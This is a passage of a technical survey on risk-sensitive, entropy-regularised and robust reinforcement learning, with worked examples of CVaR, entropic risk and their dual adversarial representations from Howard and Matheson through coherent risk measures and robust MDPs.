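# Risk-sensitive and entropy-regularised reinforcement learning and their relation to worst-case robustness

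## Expected return, risk, entropy and the worst case

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The standard aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats as an instance of the older principle of maximum expected utility. Because this expectation is an average, it can be high even if the agent's actions occasionally lead to disaster. The average is also taken over the training conditions, which may differ from those in which the agent later works.

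Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning deals with rare disasters by giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. Robust reinforcement learning deals with changes in the environment by preparing the agent for the worst of a set of environments it might meet. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly, largely so that it explores. Proofs going back to the 1970s show that, under stated conditions, a risk-averse agent or one that receives a bonus for randomness solves the same problem as an agent playing against an adversary that alters its environment. The practical value of this equivalence depends on what the adversary can change, which differs between methods.

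### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which grew out of inventory management and similar problems in the 1940s and 1950s. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it using finite sets of states and actions, transition probabilities P and rewards r. At each step the agent observes its state s and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), and the agent collects the reward r(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy π is the agent's rule, possibly random, for choosing actions.

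The return adds up the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, shrinking the later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The return is random, so the same policy can do well on one run and badly on the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning summarises the distribution of returns by its mean.

An agent can choose between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 4. The risky action gives 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The expected reward of the risky action is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so an agent that maximises expected return chooses it.

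When one decision leads to another, the agent has to weigh the immediate reward against the position in which it leaves itself. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses this trade-off. Write v(s) for the best expected return that the agent can get starting from state s. Then

v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Suppose the agent faces the choice between 4 and the gamble at every step, with γ = 0.9. The equation becomes v = max(4 + 0.9v, 7 + 0.9v), and its solution is 70. A computer can find that number by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side over and over: from 0 it gets 7, then 13.3, then 18.97, and each pass removes a tenth of the remaining error. Grand-Clément proves that the same procedure converges to a unique answer in every finite discounted MDP, and that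 some policy which always takes the same action in the same state is optimal. The argument relies on the way expectations add up from step to step. Most risk measures do not add up like that, which has caused a good deal of trouble.

### Two measures of risk

Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, considers averages suitable mainly for long-run operation, where ups and downs can even out. An agent that takes the gamble a thousand times will end up near 7,000, but an agent that takes it once, with something fragile at stake, may reasonably care more about the −20. The opposite extreme is to judge each action only by its worst outcome, which Rockafellar calls very conservative because it ignores how unlikely that outcome is. Risk measures lie between the average and the worst case.

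Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of returns. At α = 1 it is the mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. For the gamble at α = 0.2, the loss of 20 has probability 0.1, so it makes up half of the worst fifth, and the winning return of 10 makes up the other half. CVaR is therefore ½ × (−20) + ½ × 10 = −5, and an agent that maximises CVaR takes the safe 4.

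That half-and-half step is easy to get wrong. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, point out that CVaR is not, in general, the average of everything beyond a cutoff, because the calculation may have to split the probability of a single outcome. In the gamble the cutoff at 20% is 10. Averaging every outcome at or below 10 gives 7, and averaging only those strictly below it gives −20, neither of which is the CVaR. The cutoff itself is another risk measure, value-at-risk, which has the well-known defect of ignoring the size of losses beyond it. If the possible loss grew from 20 to 2,000, value-at-risk would still be 10, while CVaR would drop to −995.

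Sorting outcomes is awkward inside an optimisation. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round it in work on investment portfolios. Translated from their losses to rewards, the formula is

CVaR = max over z of { z − (1/α) × E[(z − return)⁺] },

where (z − return)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of a threshold z, or zero if it does not. With z = 10 the gamble falls short by 30 a tenth of the time, an average shortfall of 3, and the formula gives 10 − 3/0.2 = −5. Other thresholds do worse: z = 4 gives −8 and z = 12 gives −13. For any fixed threshold this is an ordinary expectation, so an algorithm can estimate it from samples and search over the threshold and the decision together.

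Entropic risk with coefficient β takes a smoother route:

entropic risk = −(1/β) log E[exp(−β × return)].

The exponential magnifies bad returns, the expectation averages the results, and the logarithm converts that average back into units of reward. At β = 0.02 the exponentials are 0.819 for the gain and 1.492 for the loss. Their weighted average is 0.886, which converts to a value of about 6.05, still well above the alternative's 4. At β = 0.1 the exponentials are 0.368 and 7.389. Their weighted average is 1.07, of which the loss contributes about 0.74 despite its small probability, and the value falls to −0.68. The agent switches to the alternative at a β of roughly 0.05. For small β the value is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance, which is 81 here. This approximation gives 6.19 at β = 0.02, close to the exact value, but 2.95 at β = 0.1, far from the exact −0.68.

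| Criterion | Worth of the risky action | Choice, with the safe action worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | risky |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 4 | indifferent |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | −5 | safe |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.02 | 6.05 | risky |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | −0.68 | safe |
| Worst outcome | −20 | safe |

Doubling every payoff doubles CVaR, as the axioms for a "coherent" risk measure require, and so changes no decision. Entropic risk lacks this property. Multiplying every payoff by five makes an agent with β = 0.02 behave as one with β = 0.1 did before, so it switches to the safe action. Interpreting a value of β therefore requires knowing the size of the rewards.

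### A bonus for randomness

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a policy that takes action a with probability π(a), it equals −Σ π(a) log π(a). It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. Entropy regularisation with temperature τ adds τ times the policy's entropy to the reward in each state. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) present this objective alongside the robust and risk-averse ones in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

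For the single choice, let x be the probability of taking the risky action. The agent maximises 7x + 4(1 − x) plus τ times the entropy. The solution is a softmax, or Boltzmann, distribution, in which each action's probability is proportional to exp(mean reward/τ). At τ = 2 the weights are exp(3.5) ≈ 33.1 for the risky action and exp(2) ≈ 7.4 for the safe one, so the agent takes the risky action about 82% of the time. *Weighted Entropy Modification for Soft Actor-Critic* (2020) describes how soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, uses the same form for its target policy, with long-run action values in place of immediate rewards.

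The entropy-regularised agent earns 6.45 on average, and the entropy bonus adds 0.95. The total, 7.40, is the soft value, which is the value of a state when the bonus counts as reward. This is higher than the 7 from always gambling, which earns no bonus. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the algorithm, recovers the standard objective as the temperature goes to zero.

The loss of 20 affects the agent's choice only through the mean. If the gamble were replaced by a certain payment of 7, the agent would still choose it 82% of the time. Randomising is not a mild form of caution either. Compared with always gambling, the mixed policy reduces the chance of losing 20 from 10% to about 8.2%, but it also lowers the CVaR at 0.2 from −5 to about −5.8, because the rest of the worst fifth of outcomes now consists of 4s instead of 10s. Proofs from 2019 onwards showed that the entropy bonus does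 correspond to an adversary, but one who alters rewards.

Here α is the CVaR level, β the entropic coefficient and τ the temperature, but other work uses these symbols differently. *Soft Actor-Critic* and a recent extension, *SACn* (2025), use α for the temperature. Ashlag and colleagues do too, and use β for the CVaR level. Rockafellar and Uryasev use α for the threshold and β for a confidence level such as 0.95, which corresponds to α = 0.05 here. Grand-Clément uses λ for both risk parameters. Sign conventions also vary. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) defines entropic risk so that a larger number is worse.

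### Chance and ignorance

So far the agent has known that the chance of losing is exactly 0.1 and has been uncertain only about how the draw would turn out. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. An agent may also be unsure of the probabilities themselves, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Ashlag and colleagues assign risk-averse reinforcement learning to aleatoric uncertainty and robust reinforcement learning to epistemic uncertainty.

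The robust objective needs an uncertainty set, a collection 𝒫 of transition probabilities that the agent considers plausible. Writing R(π, P) for the expected return of policy π when the true probabilities are P, the problem is

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

Grand-Clément reads this as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary, often called Nature, then picks the model that is worst for that policy. Suppose the agent knows only that the chance of losing, p, lies between 0.05 and 0.15. The gamble has mean 10 − 30p, so its worst mean is 5.5, and the robust agent still gambles. It would stop only if the range extended above p = 0.2. The agent guards against a wrong estimate of p, but for any given p it accepts the risk of losing 20.

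Measuring risk over models and measuring it over outcomes can give very different values for the same action. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats the unknown transition probabilities as a random variable, computes the expected return under each possible model, and applies a risk measure to the distribution of those expectations. The robust MDP is the case in which that measure is the worst case. If the chance of losing the gamble is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, its expected return is either 10 or 4. The worst case over models is therefore 4, no worse than the safe action. But the overall chance of losing is 0.1, so an agent that applies CVaR at 0.2 to outcomes values the gamble at −5.

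Experience can also teach an agent what it doesn't know about its environment, but it can't change the odds of a fair draw. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two actions, one leading to a state that pays 1 and the other to a state that pays 0, after which the agent returns to the start. The agent does not know which action is which. If a policy ignores the past, the best it can do is flip a coin each round, which guarantees an expected discounted return of 2.37 at γ = 0.9. A policy that flips a coin once, observes the result and then sticks to the better action guarantees 4.29.

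A risk-averse agent can still take dangerous actions before it has learned how likely a loss is. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that can take a short route through a hazardous cell of a grid. Two agents minimise the same CVaR of loss, but one uses its best estimate of the crash probability, while the other keeps a set of probabilities compatible with its few observations. The first drives unsafely until it has seen enough of the hazard, whereas the second avoids the short route from the start. With enough data, both avoid it because they have learned the risk and are averse to it. The same problem can arise with the gamble. Five trial plays contain no loss 59% of the time, and an agent that then treats those results as the true odds will value the gamble at 10, whatever its α or β.

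### The adversary inside a risk measure

The dual representation of a risk measure expresses it as a minimum over alternative probability distributions, as if an adversary could replace the true distribution with a worse one, within limits.

For CVaR, the adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, provided that the probabilities still sum to 1. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives both this version and the threshold formula as expressions for the same number. The adversary does best by raising the probability of the worst outcome as far as this limit allows, then the next worst, until no probability is left to assign. At α = 0.2, it can multiply the chance of losing 20 by 5, from 0.1 to 0.5. The chance of winning then falls to 0.5, and the mean of the gamble drops from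 7 to −5, which is the CVaR found earlier by averaging the worst fifth. An agent that maximises CVaR at 0.2 and is certain that the chance of losing is 0.1 therefore values the gamble exactly as a risk-neutral robust agent would if it thought the chance could be anything up to 0.5.

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on this reading to present CVaR as protection against errors in the agent's model of the world. But the cap also makes CVaR sensitive to such errors. *RAMAC* (2025) uses the same dual formula to show that CVaR can change by up to 1/α times the average change in the return. The gamble reaches this bound. If the true chance of losing is 0.12 instead of 0.1, the mean falls by 0.6, from 7 to 6.4, and CVaR at 0.2 falls by five times as much, from −5 to −8. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that CVaR may perform poorly on new data when the model of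 the tail is bad.

Entropic risk has no cap. Its adversary may choose any distribution q over the possible outcomes but pays for departing from the true distribution p. The price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q, p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)),

which is zero when the distributions agree and grows as they separate. The dual representation, which Grand-Clément gives under the name of the Donsker–Varadhan formula, is

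entropic risk = min over q of { mean return under q + KL(q, p)/β }.

A larger β makes tampering cheaper, and so makes the agent more cautious.

The proof takes two steps. Let Z be the average of exp(−βx) under p, and define a tilted distribution t(x) = p(x) exp(−βx)/Z, which shifts probability exponentially towards low returns. Substituting t into the definition of KL and rearranging turns the expression in braces into

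−(1/β) log Z + KL(q, t)/β.

The first term is the entropic risk and does not depend on q. The second is never negative and is zero only when q = t. So the minimum is the entropic risk, and the tilted distribution is the adversary's best choice. The same calculation with the signs reversed gives the softmax policy. The agent tilts its action probabilities towards high rewards and receives an entropy bonus, whereas the adversary tilts outcomes towards low returns and incurs a KL penalty.

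At β = 0.02 the penalty for tampering is high. The adversary raises the chance of losing from 0.10 to about 0.17, which lowers the mean to 4.95 and adds a penalty of 1.10, for a total of 6.05. At β = 0.1 it raises the chance to 0.69, which lowers the mean to −10.72 and adds a penalty of 10.04, for a total of −0.68. Making the loss certain would lower the mean to −20 but add a penalty of 23.03. The agent's total would then be 3.03, so the adversary stops well short of certainty.

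A third measure, entropic value-at-risk, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, so the adversary may choose any q whose KL divergence from p is at most −log α. At α = 0.2, the adversary can raise the chance of losing to about 0.86, which makes the gamble worth roughly −15.9. The same α therefore represents very different degrees of caution in the two measures that use it.

None of these adversaries can give positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the nominal model p, the one the agent trains on. The CVaR adversary can only multiply probabilities by a finite factor, which leaves a zero at zero, and the KL divergence is infinite if q gives weight to an outcome that p rules out. If p rules out a loss of 100, then neither CVaR nor entropic risk protects against that loss at any setting of α or β. An uncertainty set chosen by hand can include it, but only if someone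 thinks of it.

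## 1972 to 2000: exponential utility and games against a disturbance

Howard and Matheson (1972) introduced entropic risk to the theory of MDPs in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. They replaced the expected reward with the certain equivalent, the guaranteed sum an agent would accept in place of the random reward. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, credit them with the name "risk-sensitive", which many authors still use for this one criterion.

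Howard and Matheson assumed that raising every prize in a lottery by the same amount raises the certain equivalent by that amount. Only linear and exponential utility functions have this property. The certain equivalent is the mean under linear utility and the entropic risk under exponential utility.

### A Bellman equation that multiplies

Suppose that n steps remain and the agent is in state s. Write Wₙ(s) for the smallest value of E[exp(−β × remaining reward)] that any policy can achieve. Making this number small is the same as making the entropic risk large. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the next reward splits off as a factor:

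Wₙ₊₁(s) = min over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × exp(−β r(s, a, s′)) × Wₙ(s′), with W₀ = 1.

Because none of the factors is negative, the agent does best by making each Wₙ(s′) as small as it can, so it can plan backwards from the end, one step at a time. Rewards it has already collected multiply every option by the same number, so they don't affect its choice. With most other utility functions, the agent would have to remember how much it had earned so far. Howard and Matheson left out the discount factor, which would in effect shrink β at every step and complicate the recursion.

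Expanding the exponential shows why, for small β, entropic risk is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. If the return R has mean m and variance V, then

E[exp(−βR)] ≈ 1 − βm + β²(m² + V)/2.

In the logarithm of this the m² terms cancel, leaving −βm + β²V/2, and dividing by −β gives m − (β/2)V.

The next term in the series is β²/6 times the third central moment, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. For the gamble with a one-in-ten chance of losing 20, that moment is −1,944. At β = 0.1, adding this term changes the approximation from 2.95 to −0.29, much closer to the exact value of −0.68. The criterion therefore penalises rare large losses more than the variance term alone would.

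Howard and Matheson also treated processes that run forever. Under a fixed policy, the factors P(s, s′) × exp(−βr) form a matrix, and each step multiplies by this matrix again. The summary *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024) gives the certain equivalent per step as −(1/β) log λ, where λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. To find the best policy, Howard and Matheson alternated between computing the certain equivalents under the current policy and switching each state to the action with the highest certain equivalent.

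The eigenvalue depends on whether bad steps cluster together, as well as on the average reward. Suppose a machine earns 10 in every step it works and nothing in every step it is broken, and switches between the two conditions with probability 0.1 per step. It works half the time and earns 5 per step on average. A second machine, whose condition is decided by a fair coin flip at every step, has the same average. At β = 0.1 the second machine has a certain equivalent of 3.80 per step, but the first has only 0.98, because its bad steps come in long runs. An agent with this β would trade the first machine for a guaranteed payment of 1 per step.

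### Jacobson's game

Control engineers usually minimise costs, so their version of the criterion is (1/β) log E[exp(β × cost)], which is the entropic risk with its sign reversed. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, applied it to linear systems with quadratic costs, where the next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the control and Gaussian noise. Jacobson found that the best controller also solves a deterministic game in which an opponent chooses the disturbance.

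A single step is enough to show why. The system starts at x, the controller picks u, and the next state is x + u + w, where w is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ². The cost is u² + (x + u + w)². Write y = x + u for the state the controller is aiming at. The density of w is proportional to exp(−w²/2σ²), so the expectation of exp(β × cost) is, up to a constant, the integral over w of

exp(β × [u² + (y + w)² − w²/(2βσ²)]).

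The bracket is a quadratic in w. If it has a maximum, the integral equals the exponential of β times that maximum, multiplied by a factor that depends on the curvature but not on u. The controller can therefore replace the average over w with a maximum over w when choosing u. This is equivalent to facing an adversary who picks w to maximise the cost minus a penalty of w²/(2βσ²).

The adversary's best choice is w = 2βσ²y/(1 − 2βσ²), which leaves the controller to minimise u² + y²/(1 − 2βσ²). Setting the derivative to zero gives

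u = −x/(2 − 2βσ²).

At β = 0 this is −x/2, which removes half of the displacement and leaves the other half. At βσ² = 0.25 it is −x/1.5. The values for x = 3 and σ² = 1 are as follows.

| β | Control u | Adversary's w | Mean cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | −2 | 1 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | −2.5 | 2 | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| just below 0.5 | about −3 | about 3 | about 10 | about 1.4 |

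The last two columns describe the original system, with ordinary noise and no adversary. The first step away from β = 0 raises the mean cost by half a unit and reduces the spread by about a quarter. Later steps raise the mean cost more and reduce the spread less.

In the standard problem, with β = 0, the best control does not depend on the noise variance σ², so a controller can plan as if the noise were zero. Engineers call this certainty equivalence. Jacobson pointed out that it fails in the risk-sensitive problem, because the variance appears in the formula for u. A modified version still holds. An ordinary controller that assumed a push of w = 1 would choose −(3 + 1)/2 = −2, the same control that the risk-averse controller chooses at β = 0.25. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* describes this as planning with a forecast that the decision-maker has deliberately made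 pessimistic.

If β is negative, the controller is risk-seeking and the imaginary second player helps it. At β = −0.5 the controller chooses only −1, because it assumes the second player will add a push of −1. Jacobson's paper covers both this cooperative game and the hostile one.

The same calculation extends to many steps and many variables. Stanford's lecture slides *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator* describe a method that works backwards from the final cost, as in ordinary linear control, but inflates the cost of the next state at each stage to allow for the adversary. In the slides' numerical example, the cost depends only on the control effort and the final value of the last variable in a chain. Raising the risk coefficient from 0 to 1.25 increases the mean cost by about 5% and cuts its standard deviation by about 8%. Raising it from 0 to 2 increases the mean by 20% but cuts the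 standard deviation by only 10%.

### Where the criterion breaks down

At βσ² = 0.5 the one-step criterion becomes infinite whatever the controller does, because the Gaussian density falls off no faster than exp(βw²) grows. In the game, the adversary gains about w² from a large disturbance w and incurs a penalty of w²/(2βσ²). Once the penalty falls to w² or below, it no longer limits the size of the disturbance.

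The mathematician Peter Whittle called this point "neurotic breakdown". The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive Utility*, which follow Whittle's *Risk Sensitivity, a Strangely Pervasive Concept* (2002), describe a decision-maker so pessimistic that fear of the uncertainties overrides the known statistics. Whittle called the adversary the "phantom other". A risk-seeker can reach the opposite extreme, "euphoria", when the cost includes quadratic rewards.

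The correct condition, given in the Stanford slides, reduces to βσ² < 0.5 in this example. The notes place the breakdown at βσ² = 1, where the formula for u blows up. Between 0.5 and 1 the formula still returns a finite number, but that number is meaningless because every control has infinite cost.

Breakdown can occur only when costs can grow without limit. The gamble's worst outcome is −20, so its entropic risk never falls below −20, however large β becomes. In a finite MDP with bounded rewards and a fixed number of steps, the criterion is always finite.

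### H-infinity control

In the 1980s, control theorists worked on H-infinity control, a method without probabilities that Zames introduced in 1981. It treats the disturbance as an arbitrary signal and limits how strongly the system may amplify it. They worried that engineers' models leave things out, so a controller that is optimal for the model may behave badly on the real machine.

The one-step example already contains such a guarantee. With x = 3 and βσ² = 0.25 the adversary pays 2w², and the value of the game is 6. The control u = −2 therefore ensures that

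cost ≤ 6 + 2w²

for every w, whether or not w comes from a Gaussian distribution. The risk-neutral control of −1.5 satisfies the same inequality only if 6.75 replaces the 6. A larger β lowers the multiplier on w², but no controller can push it below 1, since w feeds straight into the next state after the controller has moved. The multiplier is 1/(2βσ²), so it reaches 1 exactly at Whittle's breakdown point. What looks like a pathology of the risk measure is also the limit of how well any controller can suppress disturbances.

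Many controllers can satisfy the same bound on amplification. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H_∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, characterised all of them and showed that the one that maximises a certain entropy integral is the steady-state risk-sensitive controller. This entropy describes how the controlled system responds to disturbances, not how random the agent's actions are, so the result is not an early case of entropy regularisation.

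For nonlinear systems, the link was first made through a limit. As the noise shrinks and the risk coefficient grows in proportion, the risk-sensitive problem becomes a deterministic game. *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines* (Baras and James, 1995) used a small-noise limit of this kind to connect the two problems for systems with finitely many states.

### Pricing the adversary in KL divergence

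The penalty on Jacobson's adversary, w²/(2βσ²), is a KL divergence (also called relative entropy) divided by β. Moving the mean of a Gaussian from 0 to w without changing its variance σ² produces a KL divergence of w²/(2σ²). The game is therefore a special case of the dual representation of entropic risk.

The adversary in the dual representation has more freedom than Jacobson's because it chooses a whole distribution. At βσ² = 0.25, its best distribution still has mean 1 but has twice the nominal variance. The extra variance raises the value of the game by an amount that does not depend on u, so the controller acts the same way in both games.

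The KL divergence between two models of a whole run is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. The adversary can therefore change the model one step at a time, with a KL penalty for each change, and the lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* use this to turn the multiplicative equation into the equation of a game. For the persistent machine, the adversary raises the chance of failure per step from 10% to about 63% and cuts the chance of repair from 10% to 0.7%. Average earnings fall to 0.11 and the KL penalty adds 0.87, which gives the same total of 0.98 as the eigenvalue. Dai Pra, Meneghini and Runggaldier used the duality to connect stochastic control with games in 1996. Lleo and Runggaldier (2026) apply it to a portfolio problem in *Risk-Sensitive Investment Management via Free Energy–Entropy Duality*.

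Because that adversary may choose any distribution, the dual representation also bounds what happens if the nominal model is wrong:

true expected cost ≤ (1/β) log E[exp(β × cost)] + KL(true, nominal)/β.

The expectation on the right uses the nominal model, so the designer can compute it in advance. In the one-step example with σ² = 1, β = 0.25 and u = −2, it contributes 7.39. If the real noise has mean 1 instead of 0, the KL term adds 2, so the bound is 9.39, compared with a true expected cost of 9.

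Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000), in *Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control*, used an inequality of this type to prove a stability result for noisy systems. The result covers systems whose model omits a part that feeds back into the rest. If the amplification of the modelled part multiplied by that of the omitted part is less than 1, disturbances cannot build up indefinitely as they go round the loop. A finite risk-sensitive cost gives the bound needed on the modelled part's amplification.

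The same paper identifies a gap in the protection. In continuous time, the adversary can change the system's drift (its average direction of movement) but not the size of the noise. Observing a path at ever finer intervals would reveal the noise level exactly, so two models with different noise levels have infinite KL divergence. Dupuis and colleagues note that the noise level is often hard to estimate, which makes this a practical problem. They propose designing with a different nominal process, broad enough to allow for several noise levels.

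### From a price to a budget

A designer may find it more natural to say how wrong the model could be than to set a price on error. Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000), in *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, solved this version of the problem. In its simplest form the adversary may choose any noise distribution whose KL divergence from the nominal one is at most d, and the worst expected cost is

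min over β > 0 of { (1/β) log E[exp(β × cost)] + d/β }.

The designer solves the risk-sensitive problem for each β and then searches over that single parameter. The budget d now determines β, so the designer no longer has to choose it subjectively.

*Minimax LQG Control* (Petersen, 2006) illustrates the formula with a single Gaussian variable of variance 1, a cost of half its square, and a budget of 0.5. The nominal expected cost is 0.5. An adversary who could only shift the mean would raise it to 1. The full adversary raises it to 1.573 by increasing the variance to about 3.15 and leaving the mean unchanged. If the real error is a shifted mean, the controller is therefore designed for a considerably worse case than the one it faces.

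In the full theory, the budget also grows with a signal that the designer chooses, such as the size of the control, so the constraint can cover errors in the dynamics as well as in the noise. In a simulation of 500 steps, Petersen made the disturbance proportional to the control, which is equivalent to an actuator whose strength could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 times its nominal value. The standard controller did slightly better at the nominal strength, but the minimax controller did much better over the range as a whole. This was a single system chosen as an illustration, and its error was of the type the method allows for. The method also works when the controller sees only noisy measurements of the state, using Whittle's 1981 solution of the corresponding risk-sensitive problem.

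### Distrust of economic models

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent applied these tools to macroeconomics, where standard theory assumed that households and governments know the true model of the economy. *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) studied economies in which everyone recognises that their models are approximations. Decision-makers in these economies have either "multiplier preferences", which penalise departures from the nominal model, or "constraint preferences", which limit the size of those departures. The two correspond to the penalty and the budget in the control literature.

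In 1995 they had applied the exponential adjustment to the value of the future again at each step. This is a nested risk measure, and it keeps β constant even when the decision-maker discounts. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* uses this kind of recursion to model how households consume and save.

Economists cannot get an engineer's estimate of the model's error, so they needed another way to choose β. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, recommend detection error probabilities, which measure how often a statistician with limited data would confuse the adversary's worst-case model with the nominal one. If the two are easy to tell apart, the decision-maker is guarding against a model that the data have already ruled out.

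At β = 0.02, the adversary raises the probability of losing the gamble from the nominal 0.10 to 0.17. In the test, a statistician who thought the two models equally likely beforehand would still pick the wrong one about 32% of the time after 20 plays, so it is reasonable to fear the adversary's model. At β = 0.1, the adversary raises the probability of losing to 0.69, and the error rate falls to about one in a thousand. An agent that has seen 20 plays consistent with the nominal odds therefore has little reason to be that cautious.

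### A known model and a single price

By 2000 the equivalence between exponential utility and a KL-penalised adversary was exact and extended well beyond linear systems. Petersen, James and Dupuis used a general nonlinear setting in a 1997 conference paper, which has the same title as their later article. Osogami spelled out the version for finite MDPs in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (2012).

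All these results assume the designer already has a nominal model. They do not address the difficulty of learning from samples, where the average of exp(β × cost) depends heavily on rare runs with very high cost. In the one-step example, the criterion is finite for βσ² below 0.5, but from 0.25 onwards exp(β × cost) has infinite variance, and a sample average can look stable for a long time before one extreme draw changes it sharply. *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem* (2025) still describes integrating reinforcement learning with stochastic control as challenging.

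A KL budget for the whole run leads to a single β because the adversary can use less of the budget in one state and more in another. If the designer instead sets a separate hard limit for each state and action, the adversary cannot shift its effort between them. Each limit then has its own Lagrange multiplier, and no single exponential criterion describes the problem.

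## 1999 to 2013: coherent risk measures and robust Markov decision processes

In the early 2000s, it became usual for robust MDPs to set separate limits at each state and action, which no single exponential criterion can describe. The theory connecting these limits with risk measures came from finance. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) examined the rules that exchanges and regulators used to limit traders' risks, proposed four properties that a good risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent".

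### Four axioms and the adversary they imply

Artzner and colleagues defined risk measures that increase as a position gets worse. Reversing the sign gives U(X), the value of a random return X, which satisfies the following axioms.

| Axiom | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | U(X) ≤ U(Y) if X ≤ Y in every outcome | A return that is never better is not worth more |
| Translation invariance | U(X + c) = U(X) + c | A guaranteed extra sum adds exactly that sum |
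| Positive homogeneity | U(kX) = kU(X) for k ≥ 0 | The choice of currency makes no difference |
| Superadditivity (subadditivity for losses) | U(X + Y) ≥ U(X) + U(Y) | Pooling two returns never creates extra risk |

Value-at-risk violates the last axiom. Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, and take two independent copies of it. At the 15% level, the cutoff for each copy is 10, because each loses only 10% of the time. At least one of the two loses 19% of the time, so the cutoff for the pair is −10, which is below 20, the sum of the separate cutoffs. CVaR at the 15% level is −10 for one copy and −12 for the pair, which is better than the sum of −20, as the axiom requires. Entropic risk satisfies only the first two axioms.

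With finitely many outcomes, every coherent measure has a dual representation of the form

U(X) = min over q in Q of E_q[X]

for some set Q of probability distributions from which the adversary chooses.

One half of the proof follows because every expectation E_q satisfies all four axioms and taking the minimum over q preserves them. In particular, an adversary who must choose one q for the pooled return X + Y can do no more damage than two adversaries who choose q separately for X and Y.

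The other half starts from the set of all returns with U(X) ≥ 0, which are called acceptable. Homogeneity and superadditivity make this set a convex cone, since scaling an acceptable return or adding two of them gives another acceptable one. A hyperplane separates the cone from any return outside it. Monotonicity puts every non-negative return inside the cone, so the hyperplane's coefficients cannot be negative, and after rescaling they form a probability distribution q. Under this q, every acceptable return has a non-negative mean and the return outside the cone has a negative mean. A return is therefore acceptable exactly when it has a non-negative mean under every q that gives all acceptable returns a non-negative mean. Translation invariance then extends the result from the sign of U to its value.

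For CVaR, Q contains the distributions that give no outcome more than 1/α times its nominal probability. Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula (*Journal of Risk*, 2000) is the linear-programming dual of the adversary's problem. The threshold z is the dual variable for the constraint that the adversary's probabilities sum to 1, and each shortfall (z − return)⁺ is the dual variable for the cap on one outcome. At the best z, the return falls below z with probability about α, so z is a value-at-risk. One calculation therefore yields the value-at-risk, the CVaR and the portfolio that maximises the CVaR. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the method to distributions with jumps, such as a finite list of scenarios, for which CVaR is still coherent.

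Entropic risk belongs to the wider class of convex risk measures, which replace the last two axioms with the weaker requirement that a mixture of two returns be worth at least the same mixture of their separate values. Zhang and colleagues give the corresponding theorem, in which the adversary may choose any distribution but incurs a penalty that depends on the choice. A coherent measure is the special case where the penalty is zero inside Q and infinite outside it.

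### The robust Bellman equation

Solving a robust MDP requires a worst-case expectation at every step. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002; journal version 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) developed the theory at about the same time. Both address the practical problem that a policy that is optimal for transition probabilities estimated from data can do badly if the estimates are slightly off.

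Give each state and action its own uncertainty set 𝒫(s, a). The robust Bellman equation is

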